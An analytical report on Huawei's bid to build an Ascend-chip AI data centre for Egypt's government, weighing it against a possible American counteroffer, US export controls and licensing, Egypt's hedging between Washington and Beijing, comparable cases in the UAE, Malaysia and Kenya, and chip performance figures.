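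China Daily and El Kadi are partly judging different things. Huawei can teach thousands of Egyptians to use its products without helping Egyptian companies develop their own. That training would still help Egypt staff an Ascend data centre, but if the staff knew only Huawei's tools, Egypt would find it harder to change supplier. Azzam suggests involving Egyptian companies in operation and maintenance, and giving universities and start-ups access to the computers. The government could write both conditions into the contract.

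### Why Huawei might offer good terms

The Egyptian contract could be worth more to Huawei than the income from 2,008 chips. As Channel Insider explains, a completed sale would show that a foreign government is willing to rely on Ascend and that Huawei can supply the chips. Huawei already has large customers at home, including China Telecom, with which it won a $1.7 billion deal in June, but it lacks a foreign customer whose working system it can show to other buyers.

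Several such buyers may exist. TheCUBE Research lists Nigeria, Pakistan, Indonesia, Vietnam and Morocco as countries considering similar deals. Huawei has also promoted its 950-series chips in South Korea, and the head of its Latin American cloud business has said the company is studying whether to sell them in that region. If an Egyptian centre helped Huawei win orders in some of these markets, the company could accept a small profit or even a loss in Egypt and recover the money later.

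Huawei has used low prices to enter new markets before. When it arrived in Africa in the late 1990s, it bid up to 15% below its Western competitors, according to research that El Kadi cites. Loans from Chinese state banks later helped it offer terms that those competitors could not match. Huawei's price in Egypt is still secret, so it is not known whether the company has made a similar offer there.

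Egypt could use Huawei's interest in the deal to ask for more than a discount. It could insist on 950-series chips for all the inference work instead of the older 910B, or ask Huawei to keep spare processors and engineers in Egypt. It could also hold back part of the payment until the system passes agreed tests, because Huawei would benefit from the publicity as soon as Egypt signed, before Egypt had working machines.

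The drawback is that Egypt would be the first confirmed foreign customer. It could not ask another foreign government how the chips perform, how often they fail or how quickly Huawei replaces them. Chinese users have experience with Ascend, but they are closer to Huawei's factories and engineers. Huawei would have a strong reason to fix early problems in Cairo, because a public failure could hurt its later sales. That incentive might weaken once Huawei had other foreign customers, so Egypt would need long-term support in the contract.

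TheCUBE Research expects Huawei to offer cheap terms, become difficult to replace, and then control the customer's future costs. Nobody can tell whether the Egyptian bid fits this pattern without seeing its prices for maintenance, upgrades and additional chips. The order's modest size would limit the initial loss if the project went badly. Azzam calls the order a first step, suitable for medium-sized government and business applications.

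### The bargaining value of a second supplier

Huawei's bid could help Egypt even if the government bought American chips. Suppose that an American centre is worth $100 million to Egypt and costs $90 million, for a net benefit of $10 million. Huawei then offers a less capable centre, worth $80 million to Egypt, for $55 million. That would give Egypt a net benefit of $25 million, so the American company would have to cut its price to $75 million to match it.

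Egypt can use Huawei's offer to bargain with the American company only if it would seriously consider buying from Huawei. If officials believed that the legal risks and the cost of later changing supplier would total $20 million, the benefit of Huawei's offer would fall to $5 million. The American company could then keep its original price. These figures are invented, but they show why the objections to Ascend also make it less useful for bargaining.

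Egypt would also be bargaining with the US government, which controls the export licences. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, removed its Huawei hardware and accepted conditions on personnel, according to theCUBE Research. In July 2026 the US moved the United Arab Emirates into a group of countries that can buy top American chips without individual licences. Egypt might also get something for turning Huawei down, but the UAE is a much richer customer and had more to offer American companies.

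The Huawei bid has drawn American attention to Egypt, but there is no public evidence so far that it has led to better terms. No American company has announced a lower price for the tender, and Washington has not publicly promised a faster licence.

A contest between suppliers suits Egypt's wider foreign policy. Hamzawy writes in *The Two Key Takeaways From Xi’s Egypt Visit* (2026) that Cairo is diversifying its military and technology partnerships without tying itself to one superpower. In L'Orient Today's *Sissi walks a diplomatic tightrope as he welcomes Xi in Cairo* (2026), Ahmed Aboudouh, a researcher at the British think tank Chatham House, calls this hedging. But Egypt also receives $1.3 billion a year in American military aid, so Washington can put pressure on Cairo too.

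El Kadi recommends that developing countries buy hardware and software from several suppliers. For AI chips alone, that advice could favour buying from Huawei as well as Nvidia. But Huawei already runs a cloud region in Cairo and helped build the government's new data centre. Giving it the AI tender too would make the state more dependent on Huawei, and American chips might spread the risk better.

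Egypt's bargaining position is strongest before it signs, because if it gives Huawei the whole tender, it can no longer improve the terms of that order by threatening to choose another supplier. A working Ascend centre could still put pressure on American suppliers in later tenders if Egypt kept enough engineers who could work with both CANN and CUDA.

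## The case for American chips

The State Department has made only a general public case for American suppliers. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the United States was ready to work with other countries on AI "in ways that respect sovereignty and expand capabilities", The Next Web reported. Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft have not argued publicly for a part in the Egyptian tender. The more detailed case for American chips is that they are more capable, that far more engineers know their software, and that Egypt could choose between several vendors. But no American company is known to have made an offer, and exporting these companies' AI chips to Egypt requires US government permission.

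### Capability, software and choice of vendor

Huawei is still far behind Nvidia in output and capability, according to Bloomberg's report, which the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah carried in Arabic. A ministry that uses more capable chips needs fewer of them for the same work, and so fewer servers, cables and spare parts.

American suppliers can also fill much larger orders. On 23 November 2026 the US government agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Huawei's Egyptian bid is for less than 1% of that number. The Qatari figure is a maximum rather than a delivery schedule, but Huawei's known offers abroad have been in the low thousands.

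Developers usually write AI programs in a framework such as PyTorch, which translates the code for whichever chip they use. Nvidia chips rely on CUDA for this translation, and researchers test most new models on them first. Egyptian engineers who download an open model can therefore usually run it on Nvidia hardware with little extra work, while on Ascend they may have to adapt the code or wait for Huawei to do it. This matters for Karnak because the ministry made it by retraining open models and will presumably want to do so again when better ones appear. More engineers also know Nvidia's tools, which makes it easier to hire staff or replace a contractor.

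Nvidia has American competitors. AMD sells rival accelerators with its own software stack, ROCm, and Google and Amazon rent out chips of their own design. If Nvidia's price were too high, Egypt could get a quote from AMD, and programs written in PyTorch would need fewer changes than programs written directly for CUDA. Competition could lower Egypt's price, but it would not help if Washington refused permission, because all these companies depend on the same US licensing office.

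American officials have not explained what respecting sovereignty would mean in Egypt. A ministry could own American machines, keep them in Cairo and run them with Egyptian staff under Egyptian law. If an American cloud company ran the machines instead, Egypt would have less day-to-day control. Either way, the US government could attach conditions to the chips.

### The US counteroffer

When the Trump administration learned of Huawei's bid, the State Department contacted American companies about forming a consortium to make a competing bid. Al-Eqtisadiah's version of the story names Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft among the companies. Bloomberg's sources for the talks asked not to be named because the talks were confidential.

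| Company | Response to Bloomberg | Other known links to Egypt's plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Did not respond | Vodafone and Cassava plan to use its chips; the ministry was preparing a memorandum with it |
| AMD | Did not respond | None reported |
| Microsoft | Declined to comment | Discussed connecting Karnak to its cloud |

Channel Insider reported that none of the three had confirmed by 27 August that it would take part. Lee wrote in September that Washington had responded with a rival offer, but as of 5 December neither the US government nor any American company was known to have confirmed a bid for the tender. The US consortium that Hindi met in early September was discussing the separate Heka Data project. An American company may still have bid confidentially, since Huawei's own bid became public only through Bloomberg's reporting. But no American price, chip count or schedule is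 publicly available to compare with Huawei's. It is also unclear which uses an American bid would cover and whether Washington would forbid any.

The companies may not be very interested. American infrastructure companies have not traditionally treated Egypt as a market, The Next Web notes, and the country has not been a priority in the administration's AI diplomacy. The order is small, and the same companies have far larger customers in the Gulf. The State Department would have to persuade them to commit engineers and managers to a contract that matters more to Washington than to their sales.

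### The programme for exporting complete AI systems

The US government already has a programme meant for cases like this, the American AI Exports Program. President Trump ordered it in July 2025 in Executive Order 14320, and the Commerce Department launched it that October, according to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. The department has since renamed it the American SI Exports Program, after "super intelligence", the administration's current term for AI.

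Under the programme, companies form a consortium and offer a complete package, which American diplomats then promote to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets out five layers that each package must cover:

1. chips, servers, networking and cloud services
2. systems for collecting and labelling data
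3. AI models
4. security for the models and systems
5. applications for a particular field, such as healthcare or government administration

An American company must lead each consortium. Officials presume that the hardware has enough American content if at least 51% of its value comes from the United States. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in or controlled from a "country of concern", a category that includes China. An American package for Egypt could not, for example, use Huawei's Cairo cloud region or employ PowerChina as a subcontractor.

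Egypt could try to get Karnak into an American package. In exceptional cases the department can accept a package in which a foreign company supplies the main hardware or the AI models, but only for that company's home country. The department will not approve a package with open-weight models from developers in a country of concern, so it might reject a version of Karnak built on a Chinese model. Egypt could also buy the American hardware and run Karnak on it separately, because a buyer does not have to take all five layers.

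A chosen package may get introductions to foreign governments, priority in export-licence reviews, and referrals to federal lenders. But the notice explicitly does not guarantee a licence, financing or federal support for a particular contract, which are the things Egypt would most want to know about.

Egypt fits the programme's aims well. The notice favours proposals for markets where demand already exists and where American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. But the programme had still produced no deals by late August.

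The export program has moved slowly since then. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). According to IANS' *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026), Commerce Department official David Fogel said this was three times what the department had expected, and officials warned that they had too few staff. The department had planned to check each application within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days, which would have meant decisions by about 20 September, but it did not name the first consortia until 16 November.

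The department chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies. Microsoft and IBM are among the leaders (INDIA New England News, *Indian American-Led Tech Giants Among Companies Selected for U.S. AI Export Initiative*, 2026). But many packages may not suit the Egyptian tender. Salesforce, for instance, is offering its cloud platform, data-management tools and AI agents (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). These could help a ministry automate its work but would not give the state its own training cluster.

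A new phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, may be more useful to Egypt. Stan reports that companies can now seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers. A chip supplier and a builder could therefore apply for support for the Egyptian tender alone. It is not known whether anyone has done so.

As of 5 December, no completed sale through the programme had been publicly reported. The Qatari agreement came a week after the first selections, but the Commerce Department presents it as a deal between governments and does not credit the export programme.

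Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme for economic statecraft, not just approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. By that standard Egypt is a better test of the programme than Qatar, because Gulf states can attract American companies with their own money, while Egypt probably needs Washington's help to get an offer.

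### Licensing chips for Egypt

The licence requirement comes from a rule the Commerce Department issued in October 2023. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the chip and the destination.

To classify a chip, exporters calculate its "total processing performance", which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, which went on sale in 2020, can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the rule's main threshold of 4,800. Even a six-year-old data-centre chip can therefore need a licence, so Egypt could not avoid the procedure by ordering slightly older chips.

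The destination matters because the rule uses existing US country groups. Egypt is in a group that Washington created over concerns about missile technology, unrelated to Egypt's AI plans. The 2023 rule required officials to presume approval for countries in this group, unless the buyer or its parent company was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. On paper, then, an Egyptian ministry should start from a favourable position.

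The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, and states what it wants to ship, who will use it and for what purpose. The departments of State, War (formerly Defense) and Energy can also review the application. A 1995 executive order gives the agencies 90 days to settle a case or refer it to the president, not counting time spent waiting for information from the applicant. Ninety days would be a quarter of Huawei's proposed construction time, but an American supplier could prepare the building and power supply during the review, so the opening would not necessarily be delayed by three months.

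The Qatari agreement is a recent example of the conditions that Washington may attach to its approval:

- controls on physical access to the chips
- controls on remote access, meaning use of the chips over a network
- checks on customers' identities
- continuing monitoring of compliance by BIS

Up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips are for data centres that US companies operate in Qatar, and up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company.

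US officials might ask less of Egypt, because 2,008 chips are a much smaller risk than 300,000. But the intended users include the military and surveillance services, and US officials could ask which units would use the machines and bar some of those units. An Egyptian general might find that unacceptable, but a civilian ministry running Karnak would have less reason to object and might welcome strict rules about who can enter the building.

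The regulations allow BIS to revise, suspend or revoke any licence without notice. Chips already in Egypt would keep running, but the operator could have trouble getting replacements or expanding the centre. Egypt could limit the damage by making payment depend on the licence and by keeping spare chips in the country.

### The warning about Ascend chips

Washington also claims some authority over chips that Huawei makes in China. In May 2025 the Commerce Department issued guidance on General Prohibition 10 of the US export regulations. This rule forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, transport, use or service a covered item if they know that someone has broken the regulations in connection with it.

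The department's argument for applying this to Ascend runs as follows:

1. US export rules cover some foreign-made goods, including certain chips that companies design with American software or make with equipment based on American technology.
2. Huawei is on the Entity List, so a manufacturer needs US permission to make such chips for it.
3. Huawei's Ascend chips probably depended on this software or equipment, and the companies involved probably did not have permission.
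4. Someone who knows this and still uses the chips may therefore break US law as well.

Under the regulations, a person "knows" something if they are aware that it is very likely. The department's guidance therefore made it harder for a buyer to plead ignorance. It named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, so it covers the older chip that Egypt might receive for inference. The 950 series was not yet on sale, but the same argument would apply to it if Huawei still depends on American software or equipment.

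When the department dropped the global wording from its announcement, it also said it was only alerting industry to the risks of using advanced Chinese processors (Lim, 2025, *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*). The new wording did not change General Prohibition 10, which has no exemption for users abroad. As of 5 December, there was no public report that the department had withdrawn the guidance or punished a foreign user of Ascend chips under it.

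Washington would find it hard to prosecute an Egyptian ministry. Banks, builders and telecom companies have more to lose, because many of them need American technology or do business in dollars. The US could also add an Egyptian data-centre operator to the Entity List, which would make it hard for the operator to buy from Nvidia. A bank might decline to finance an Ascend centre for these reasons, even if no US official contacted it.

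The warning has weaknesses, though. The third step of the argument depends on how Huawei's chips are made, and it becomes weaker as China replaces American tools with its own. Lim reports that China has also threatened legal consequences for any organisation that implements or helps to implement the US measures, so an Egyptian company with business in both countries could face those consequences for complying with them. Above all, a legal threat against Ascend gives Egypt a reason to be careful with Huawei but does not improve the American offer, and Egypt would still need someone to sell it the alternative.

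### Changes in American policy

Egypt also has to consider how often the US changes its rules. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a plan to extend chip controls to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it that May, partly to avoid losing markets to Huawei, according to The Next Web. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, pointed to reports of Malaysia's Huawei project as a justification, Lim writes.

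In November 2026 the US tightened its export controls again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to stop customers from getting around export restrictions by using chips in another country over a network. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Tanner, in *US tightens AI chip exports to data centres in SEA and Brazil*, says the rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia and Brazil.

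Exporters now need new licences to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided that these countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" that someone would divert the chips elsewhere. Companies with pending or continuing sales have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get the licences, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Johnson adds that the Commerce Department used an emergency-style procedure that let it skip the usual advance notice and public comment.

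The rule is a warning to Egypt that conditions can change quickly. A Brazilian or Malaysian company could have planned a data centre under one set of rules in October and needed a new licence in November. Defenders of American supply can reply that the government imposed a licence requirement, not a ban, and gave companies time to comply. Egypt is not one of the five countries and has needed licences since 2023 anyway. Rule changes can also help buyers, as the UAE found in July.

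The rule may affect Egypt's plan to sell computing abroad more than the government tender. Data centres must now check their customers carefully, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them. An Egyptian operator with Nvidia chips would probably have to turn away a Chinese-owned company that wanted to train an advanced model. Egyptian schools or hospitals using Karnak would be unlikely to cause such problems. Egypt could therefore lose more money under a rule like this if it relies heavily on foreign customers to pay for its data centres.

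Some of this uncertainty would remain if Egypt bought from Huawei, because tighter US controls could reduce Huawei's output too. But with American chips, the ministry and the supplier must also wait for a third party's decision, even if they agree on everything.

### The stalled data centre in Kenya

Al-Eqtisadiah's version of the Bloomberg report mentions a stalled American data centre in Kenya that the Biden administration once held up as a model of its AI diplomacy in Africa. This is almost certainly the $1 billion project that Microsoft and G42 announced in May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington. They planned to build a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria.

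Kenya's project had a well-known American company, a wealthy Gulf partner and the White House's support. Egypt's government tender does not yet have that much backing, so an American announcement in Cairo would be weak evidence that a centre would open. Egypt's project does have some advantages. It is much smaller, and the state would use the machines, so the builder would not have to find enough commercial customers first.

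Al-Eqtisadiah does not explain why the Kenyan project stalled. Problems with electricity or payment could arise with any supplier, including Huawei. If Microsoft had lost interest, that would be a worse sign for the counteroffer, because the State Department also approached Microsoft about Egypt.

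## The case for dealing with both

Egypt could also keep Huawei and the Americans competing for its business instead of committing to either. President Sisi's government has bought weapons and mobile-phone equipment this way for years. As of 5 December, however, no Egyptian official had publicly proposed it for the AI tender, and its advocates are mostly outside analysts.

### Who makes the case

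The nearest thing to an official position is in the Egyptian Presidency's *Egypt-China Joint Communiqué on the Further Deepening of their Comprehensive Strategic Partnership* (2026), issued during Xi's visit, in which the Chinese side commends "the principle of strategic balance established by Egypt". Both governments agreed the wording, so Cairo evidently likes to be known for balancing between powers, but the sentence is about foreign policy in general. Hindi, the communications minister, was just as general in early September, when he said Egypt was seeking international partners that specialise in data centres and wanted investment that brings advanced technology, according to Business Today Egypt's *Egypt explores major data center, AI hub with US consortium* (2026).

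*Egypt as a Middle Power* (Haggag, 2026), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, calls Egypt's policy "strategic partnership without strategic alignment". Egypt deals with the United States and China separately, takes what it can from each, and stays out of their rivalry. The paper, published in June before Huawei's bid became public, warns Washington that Egypt may move closer to China if forced to choose. Channel Insider expects a rival American bid to strengthen Egypt's bargaining position in the tender.

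### Egypt's relations with Washington and Beijing

Egypt's ties with the United States are mainly about security. Egypt receives $1.3 billion a year in military aid, is a Major Non-NATO Ally, and gives American forces preferential passage through the Suez Canal and the use of its airspace. In 2013, after the Egyptian military removed the Muslim Brotherhood government, the Obama administration temporarily withheld some major weapons. Haggag believes this convinced Cairo that it needed other suppliers. American weapons made up 23% of Egypt's arms imports between 2013 and 2023, down from 75% in the previous decade. Officials who remember the suspension have good reason to worry about chips that depend on a licence Washington can revoke.

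Egypt's ties with China are mostly economic. Magdy (2026), in *China builds ‘soft power’ with Egypt*, puts Chinese investment in the country at more than $10 billion and annual trade at about $20 billion, compared with $15.7 billion of trade with the United States in 2025. In 2022, however, China's direct investment in Egypt was $956 million, less than half the American figure of $2.3 billion, although the Chinese figure was rising and the American one falling. Military contacts are growing too. In August 2026 the two air forces held a multi-day exercise at bases across Egypt, the first combat exercise between China's J-16 fighters and Egypt's French-made Rafales.

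Egypt can keep these relationships apart as long as it buys motorways from one side and tanks from the other. An AI data centre for the military and the civil registry belongs to both tracks at once. Two earlier purchases show how differently such cases can end:

- **5G networks:** Washington warned its partners against Huawei's equipment. Egypt used it anyway, but brought in the Finnish company Nokia as well.
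- **Fighter jets:** Washington would not sell Egypt the F-35, in order to preserve Israel's military advantage, so Egypt turned to Russia for the Su-35. It cancelled that deal after the first Trump administration and then the Biden administration applied pressure, including threats of sanctions.

Egypt could also turn to Europe for 5G equipment, from Nokia, and for fighters, with the French Rafale, but it has no such third option for AI chips. The tender resembles the 5G case because Huawei is already well established in Egypt, and the Su-35 case because the armed forces would be among the users. Haggag lists AI systems, 5G and advanced fighters among the technologies on which the United States has restricted its allies' dealings with China and Russia.

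### Xi's visit and the American meeting after it

The communiqué dates Xi's state visit to 1 and 2 September, two days rather than the three announced. It covers AI and data centres in three places. The presidents encouraged companies from both countries to take part in joint projects in several fields, including AI. They agreed to expand cooperation on "cloud computing, data centers, the data-driven economy, semiconductors, cybersecurity" and other technologies. Egypt also praised China's initiative to launch a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

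The communiqué does not mention Huawei, the tender, a sum of money or a deadline. Egypt could buy every chip from Nvidia without breaking its terms. Xinhua's *Xi calls on China, Egypt to enhance mutual support, deepen cooperation* (2026) reports that Xi listed communications technology among the "traditional fields" of cooperation, and the digital economy, electric vehicles and aerospace among the new ones.

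Some of the detail may be in other documents. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *China and Egypt Expand Their Economic and Security Partnership* (2026) reports that five agreements and memorandums were signed in front of the two presidents. Government agencies and companies signed more than 20 other documents on technology, finance, the digital economy and transport. One of these could concern data centres, but Egypt has not announced an award to Huawei since then.

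By 3 September, a day after the visit ended, the communications ministry was publicising Hindi's meeting with Heka Data and the US consortium of data-centre developers. They discussed the project's preliminary size, phases and need for reliable electricity, and the developers offered to work with the government on the necessary studies. The timing looks like a message to Washington, and Lee presents the meeting and the Nvidia-based deal that followed as a sequel to Xi's trip.

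But Hindi was talking to American companies before Huawei's bid became public. Arab Finance reported that he met Amazon Web Services in May to discuss specialised computing infrastructure for AI models. The September meeting probably continued that effort, even if someone chose the date for effect.

### Three strategies and their costs

"Dealing with both" can mean using one supplier's bid to get a better offer from the other, splitting the work between two systems, or postponing the choice. Egypt has published no cost estimate for any of these, so the calculations below use illustrative numbers.

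| Strategy | Staff | Software | Equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one bid to improve the other | A small evaluation team for a few months | Test versions of a few programs for both systems | Borrowed or rented test machines |
| Split the work | Two groups of specialists for as long as both systems run | Two maintained versions of every shared service | Two stocks of spares and some idle reserve |
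| Postpone | Existing staff, with few machines to learn on | Probably written for CUDA in the meantime | None bought; rent for outside capacity |

Using one bid to improve the other is the cheapest option, because Egypt would still buy only one system. The ministry would write a specification that both suppliers could meet and give them the same tests, such as retraining Karnak and having it answer a large batch of questions. It would then compare the full cost over several years, including support. Its engineers would have to adapt Karnak to Huawei's software for the test, but they would need to do that anyway if Huawei won.

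Dealing with both requires two real bids. As long as there is no American offer, Huawei has little reason to improve its own. The Nvidia chips that Vodafone and Cassava plan to rent out put only limited pressure on Huawei because they would not suit the military.

Splitting the work between two makers' chips would make the largest training runs much slower, because chips from different makers use different software and networks and can't easily train one model together. Suppose Egypt replaced half of Huawei's 1,408 training chips with American chips of equal speed. A training run that took 30 days on the full cluster would take about 60 on either half. The ministry could train two models at once, though, so its overall capacity would stay the same.

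It could avoid this by using one supplier's chips for all training and the other's for all inference. Engineers would then have to convert each new version of Karnak for the second system and check its answers, since chips can round numbers slightly differently.

The extra staff would be a permanent expense. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one engineer on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If each system needs its own specialist on duty, Egypt would need ten, and the five for Ascend could be harder to find.

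Dealing with both suppliers protects Egypt against losing either one, but only if the remaining system has enough capacity to take over essential work. If essential public services need 300 inference chips, Egypt must be able to free 300 on either system at short notice, and the software must already be adapted to run on both. Otherwise the loss of one supplier would still shut down some services. The two systems also cannot share spare parts, so an Nvidia board cannot replace a broken Ascend one.

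Using both Huawei and American chips is harder than mixing suppliers in the 5G network. Mobile networks follow common international standards, so a phone can move from a Huawei mast to a Nokia mast without its owner noticing. Huawei's CANN and Nvidia's CUDA have no such common standard. Brazil is a closer comparison because it is building one Chinese and one American supercomputer, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Keeping the machines separate avoids the problem of joining them, but Brazil will still have to pay to run both.

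Egypt might end up using both Huawei and American chips without planning to. If Huawei won the tender and civilian ministries rented Nvidia chips from Vodafone and Cassava, the state would own the Huawei system, while private companies would pay for the Nvidia system's staff and spare parts. This is probably the cheapest way to have both. The ministries would still have to maintain two versions of any service they wanted to move between the systems.

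Egypt may already be postponing the choice. By 5 December, 101 days had passed since Bloomberg reported the bid, and Alhurra noted at the end of August that the government had not said when it expected to decide. Nobody outside the government knows whether the delay is a tactic or ordinary slowness. Waiting has advantages, because another country may buy Ascend 950 chips first and find out how well they work, and American companies can prepare a bid under the new phase of the export programme.

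But waiting also favours American suppliers, because ministries that need computing in the meantime will probably rent it from cloud companies that mostly use Nvidia chips, and their programmers will write for CUDA. The longer that goes on, the more it would cost to move to Ascend, and the less useful Huawei's bid would be as a bargaining tool. Huawei could also sell the chips to someone else while Egypt waits.

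### The United Arab Emirates: giving up Huawei in stages

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, used to buy servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said it would phase out those purchases (Fortune, 2023). "We cannot work with both sides," he said that month (Fortune, April 2024). Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion partnership with G42 the following April. To complete the deal, G42 had Huawei equipment dismantled in front of Microsoft officials, according to L'Orient Today, which cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, welcomed the partnership because it pushed Huawei out (Fortune, June 2024).

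The larger reward, easier access to American chips, came on 10 July 2026, two years and seven months after Xiao's announcement. The US Commerce Department removed the UAE from the missile-technology group it had shared with Egypt. The licence exemption for Emirati government agencies explicitly includes the defence ministry and armed forces. That is an attractive precedent for Egypt, whose government wants computing for its military.

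Removing Huawei equipment was only part of what the UAE did to win looser American export controls. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists the official reasons for the change as military cooperation against Iran, the UAE's own export controls and Emirati investment in the United States worth more than $1 trillion. G42's Huawei equipment is not among those reasons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE has reaffirmed a promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure.

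Two Emirati AI companies, which Adeli identifies as G42 and its subsidiary Core42, also received licence-free access, but they must become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval to keep it. An Egyptian government that wants sovereign AI would find it hard to let its main AI company become American. Adeli calls the American approach "negotiated inclusion", meaning that Washington bargains with each country over access instead of setting fixed tiers.

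Huawei remained a major provider of 5G and cloud services in the Gulf after G42 removed Huawei's equipment. The Emirates as a country therefore kept dealing with both sides, but G42 had to choose between them to get the best American chips.

### Malaysia: withdrawing an announcement

Malaysia's case was over much faster. The deputy communications minister promised 3,000 units of Huawei's main AI product by 2026, along with a model from DeepSeek, in a May 2025 speech that her office later retracted. David Sacks responded for the White House on X that "the full Chinese stack is here". A day after the speech, Malaysia was distancing itself from the plan.

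Malaysia had more American business at risk than Egypt does. Free Malaysia Today reported that Oracle and other US companies were planning huge data centres there and wanted to fill them with Nvidia chips. It also reported that American officials already suspected traders of sending such chips on to China through Malaysia. The Malaysian government therefore had strong reason to avoid a public quarrel over a few thousand Huawei processors.

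Malaysia gained no visible lasting benefit from the retraction. Washington's new licence rule of November 2026 applied to Malaysia too, although the rule dealt with a separate complaint and it is unclear whether the Huawei project quietly went ahead. Even so, a country that backs away from Huawei without getting a written commitment from Washington can face new American restrictions 18 months later.

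Egypt has been more careful so far, because it has not announced a decision it might have to reverse. But it has less room for quiet diplomacy than before Bloomberg's report. CNN reported in September that Washington wants other countries to pick a side on AI, so an award to Huawei would now attract attention immediately.

### What Egypt has to bargain with

Egypt cannot offer as much money as the UAE did. Its external debt exceeds $165 billion, and its current IMF programme ends in December 2026, according to theCUBE Research. The United States has the largest share of votes at the IMF, so Cairo has to consider American goodwill whenever it needs a new loan. China also offers help, including a larger currency swap that the two presidents welcomed in September, but this help does not replace the IMF.

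Egypt's strength is its position. It controls the Suez Canal, which has become more important since the war with Iran disrupted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. It also keeps the peace with Israel, and it helped mediate in Gaza and in the Iran conflict. In 2024 the IMF, the European Union, the UAE and others put together about $70 billion to prevent an economic collapse in Egypt. Haggag links this support to Egypt's stabilising role during the war in Gaza.

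That bargaining power has worked better for getting rescue money than advanced technology. Egypt was already a close American security partner when Washington refused to sell it the F-35. Threatening the canal or the peace with Israel over 2,008 chips would also be risky, because Egypt depends on both and American officials would doubt the threat. Haggag warns that Washington could set firm limits on what its partners may buy from China, which would make the strategy harder to sustain.

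Egypt would have a better chance with a small request, and it does not need a general exemption like the UAE's to equip one government project. It could offer to keep Huawei out of the AI tender, while leaving the company's phone and cloud business alone, in return for a fixed-price American bid and an export licence issued before Egypt pays anything. Washington could agree to this without changing its rules, and Egypt would not have to turn Huawei down until it had the licence.

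## What the chips can do and whether they can be delivered

On paper, the chips in Huawei's bid are together equivalent to about 400 of Nvidia's B300, a leading American chip that Egypt could realistically order in late 2026. That is enough to adapt Arabic language models and run them for the public, but not to train a model that rivals the best in the world. Huawei can probably make enough chips for such a small order, although its Chinese customers want many more. American companies make far more chips, but Egypt would need an offer from one of them and a US export licence.

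### How the chips compare

Chipmakers give an AI chip's speed in petaflops (PFLOPS), each equal to a thousand trillion arithmetic operations per second. The figure depends on the number format. FP16 stores each number in 16 bits, FP8 in eight and FP4 in four. Shorter numbers let a chip do more operations per second and use less memory, but they make the results less precise. Developers usually train models in 16-bit formats or, increasingly, FP8, and often run the finished models in FP8 or FP4.

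Memory size determines how many chips it takes to hold a model. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. It limits how fast a model can generate an answer, because the chips have to reread the model's weights for each new token. The links between chips matter most in training, when the chips exchange corrections to those weights.

| Chip | FP16 (PFLOPS) | FP8 (PFLOPS) | FP4 (PFLOPS) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links, both directions |
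|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 0.486 | 0.919 | 1.783 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s | 1.7 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910B (estimate) | 0.39 | Not supported | Not supported | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 0.4 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 | 1.98 | Not supported | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 1.1 TB/s |

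The speeds for the 950DT are Huawei's figures for a 64-chip liquid-cooled rack, divided by 64. Huawei also sells the chip in an air-cooled, eight-chip server, where it runs about 12% slower. The American figures are the makers' own and leave out "sparsity", a technique that doubles the advertised speed but only helps models in which half the weights are zero.

The 910B figures are half those of the 910C, which combines two processors of the 910B's type in one package. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said a system with 384 of the 910C chips runs at 300 PFLOPS, which is 0.78 PFLOPS per chip.

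The quantities in the bid fit Huawei's two products. The 1,408 training chips would fill exactly 22 of the racks, and the 600 inference chips would fill 75 of the servers. Huawei has not said whether it would use them, but Egypt should find out, because the same chip runs at different speeds in each.

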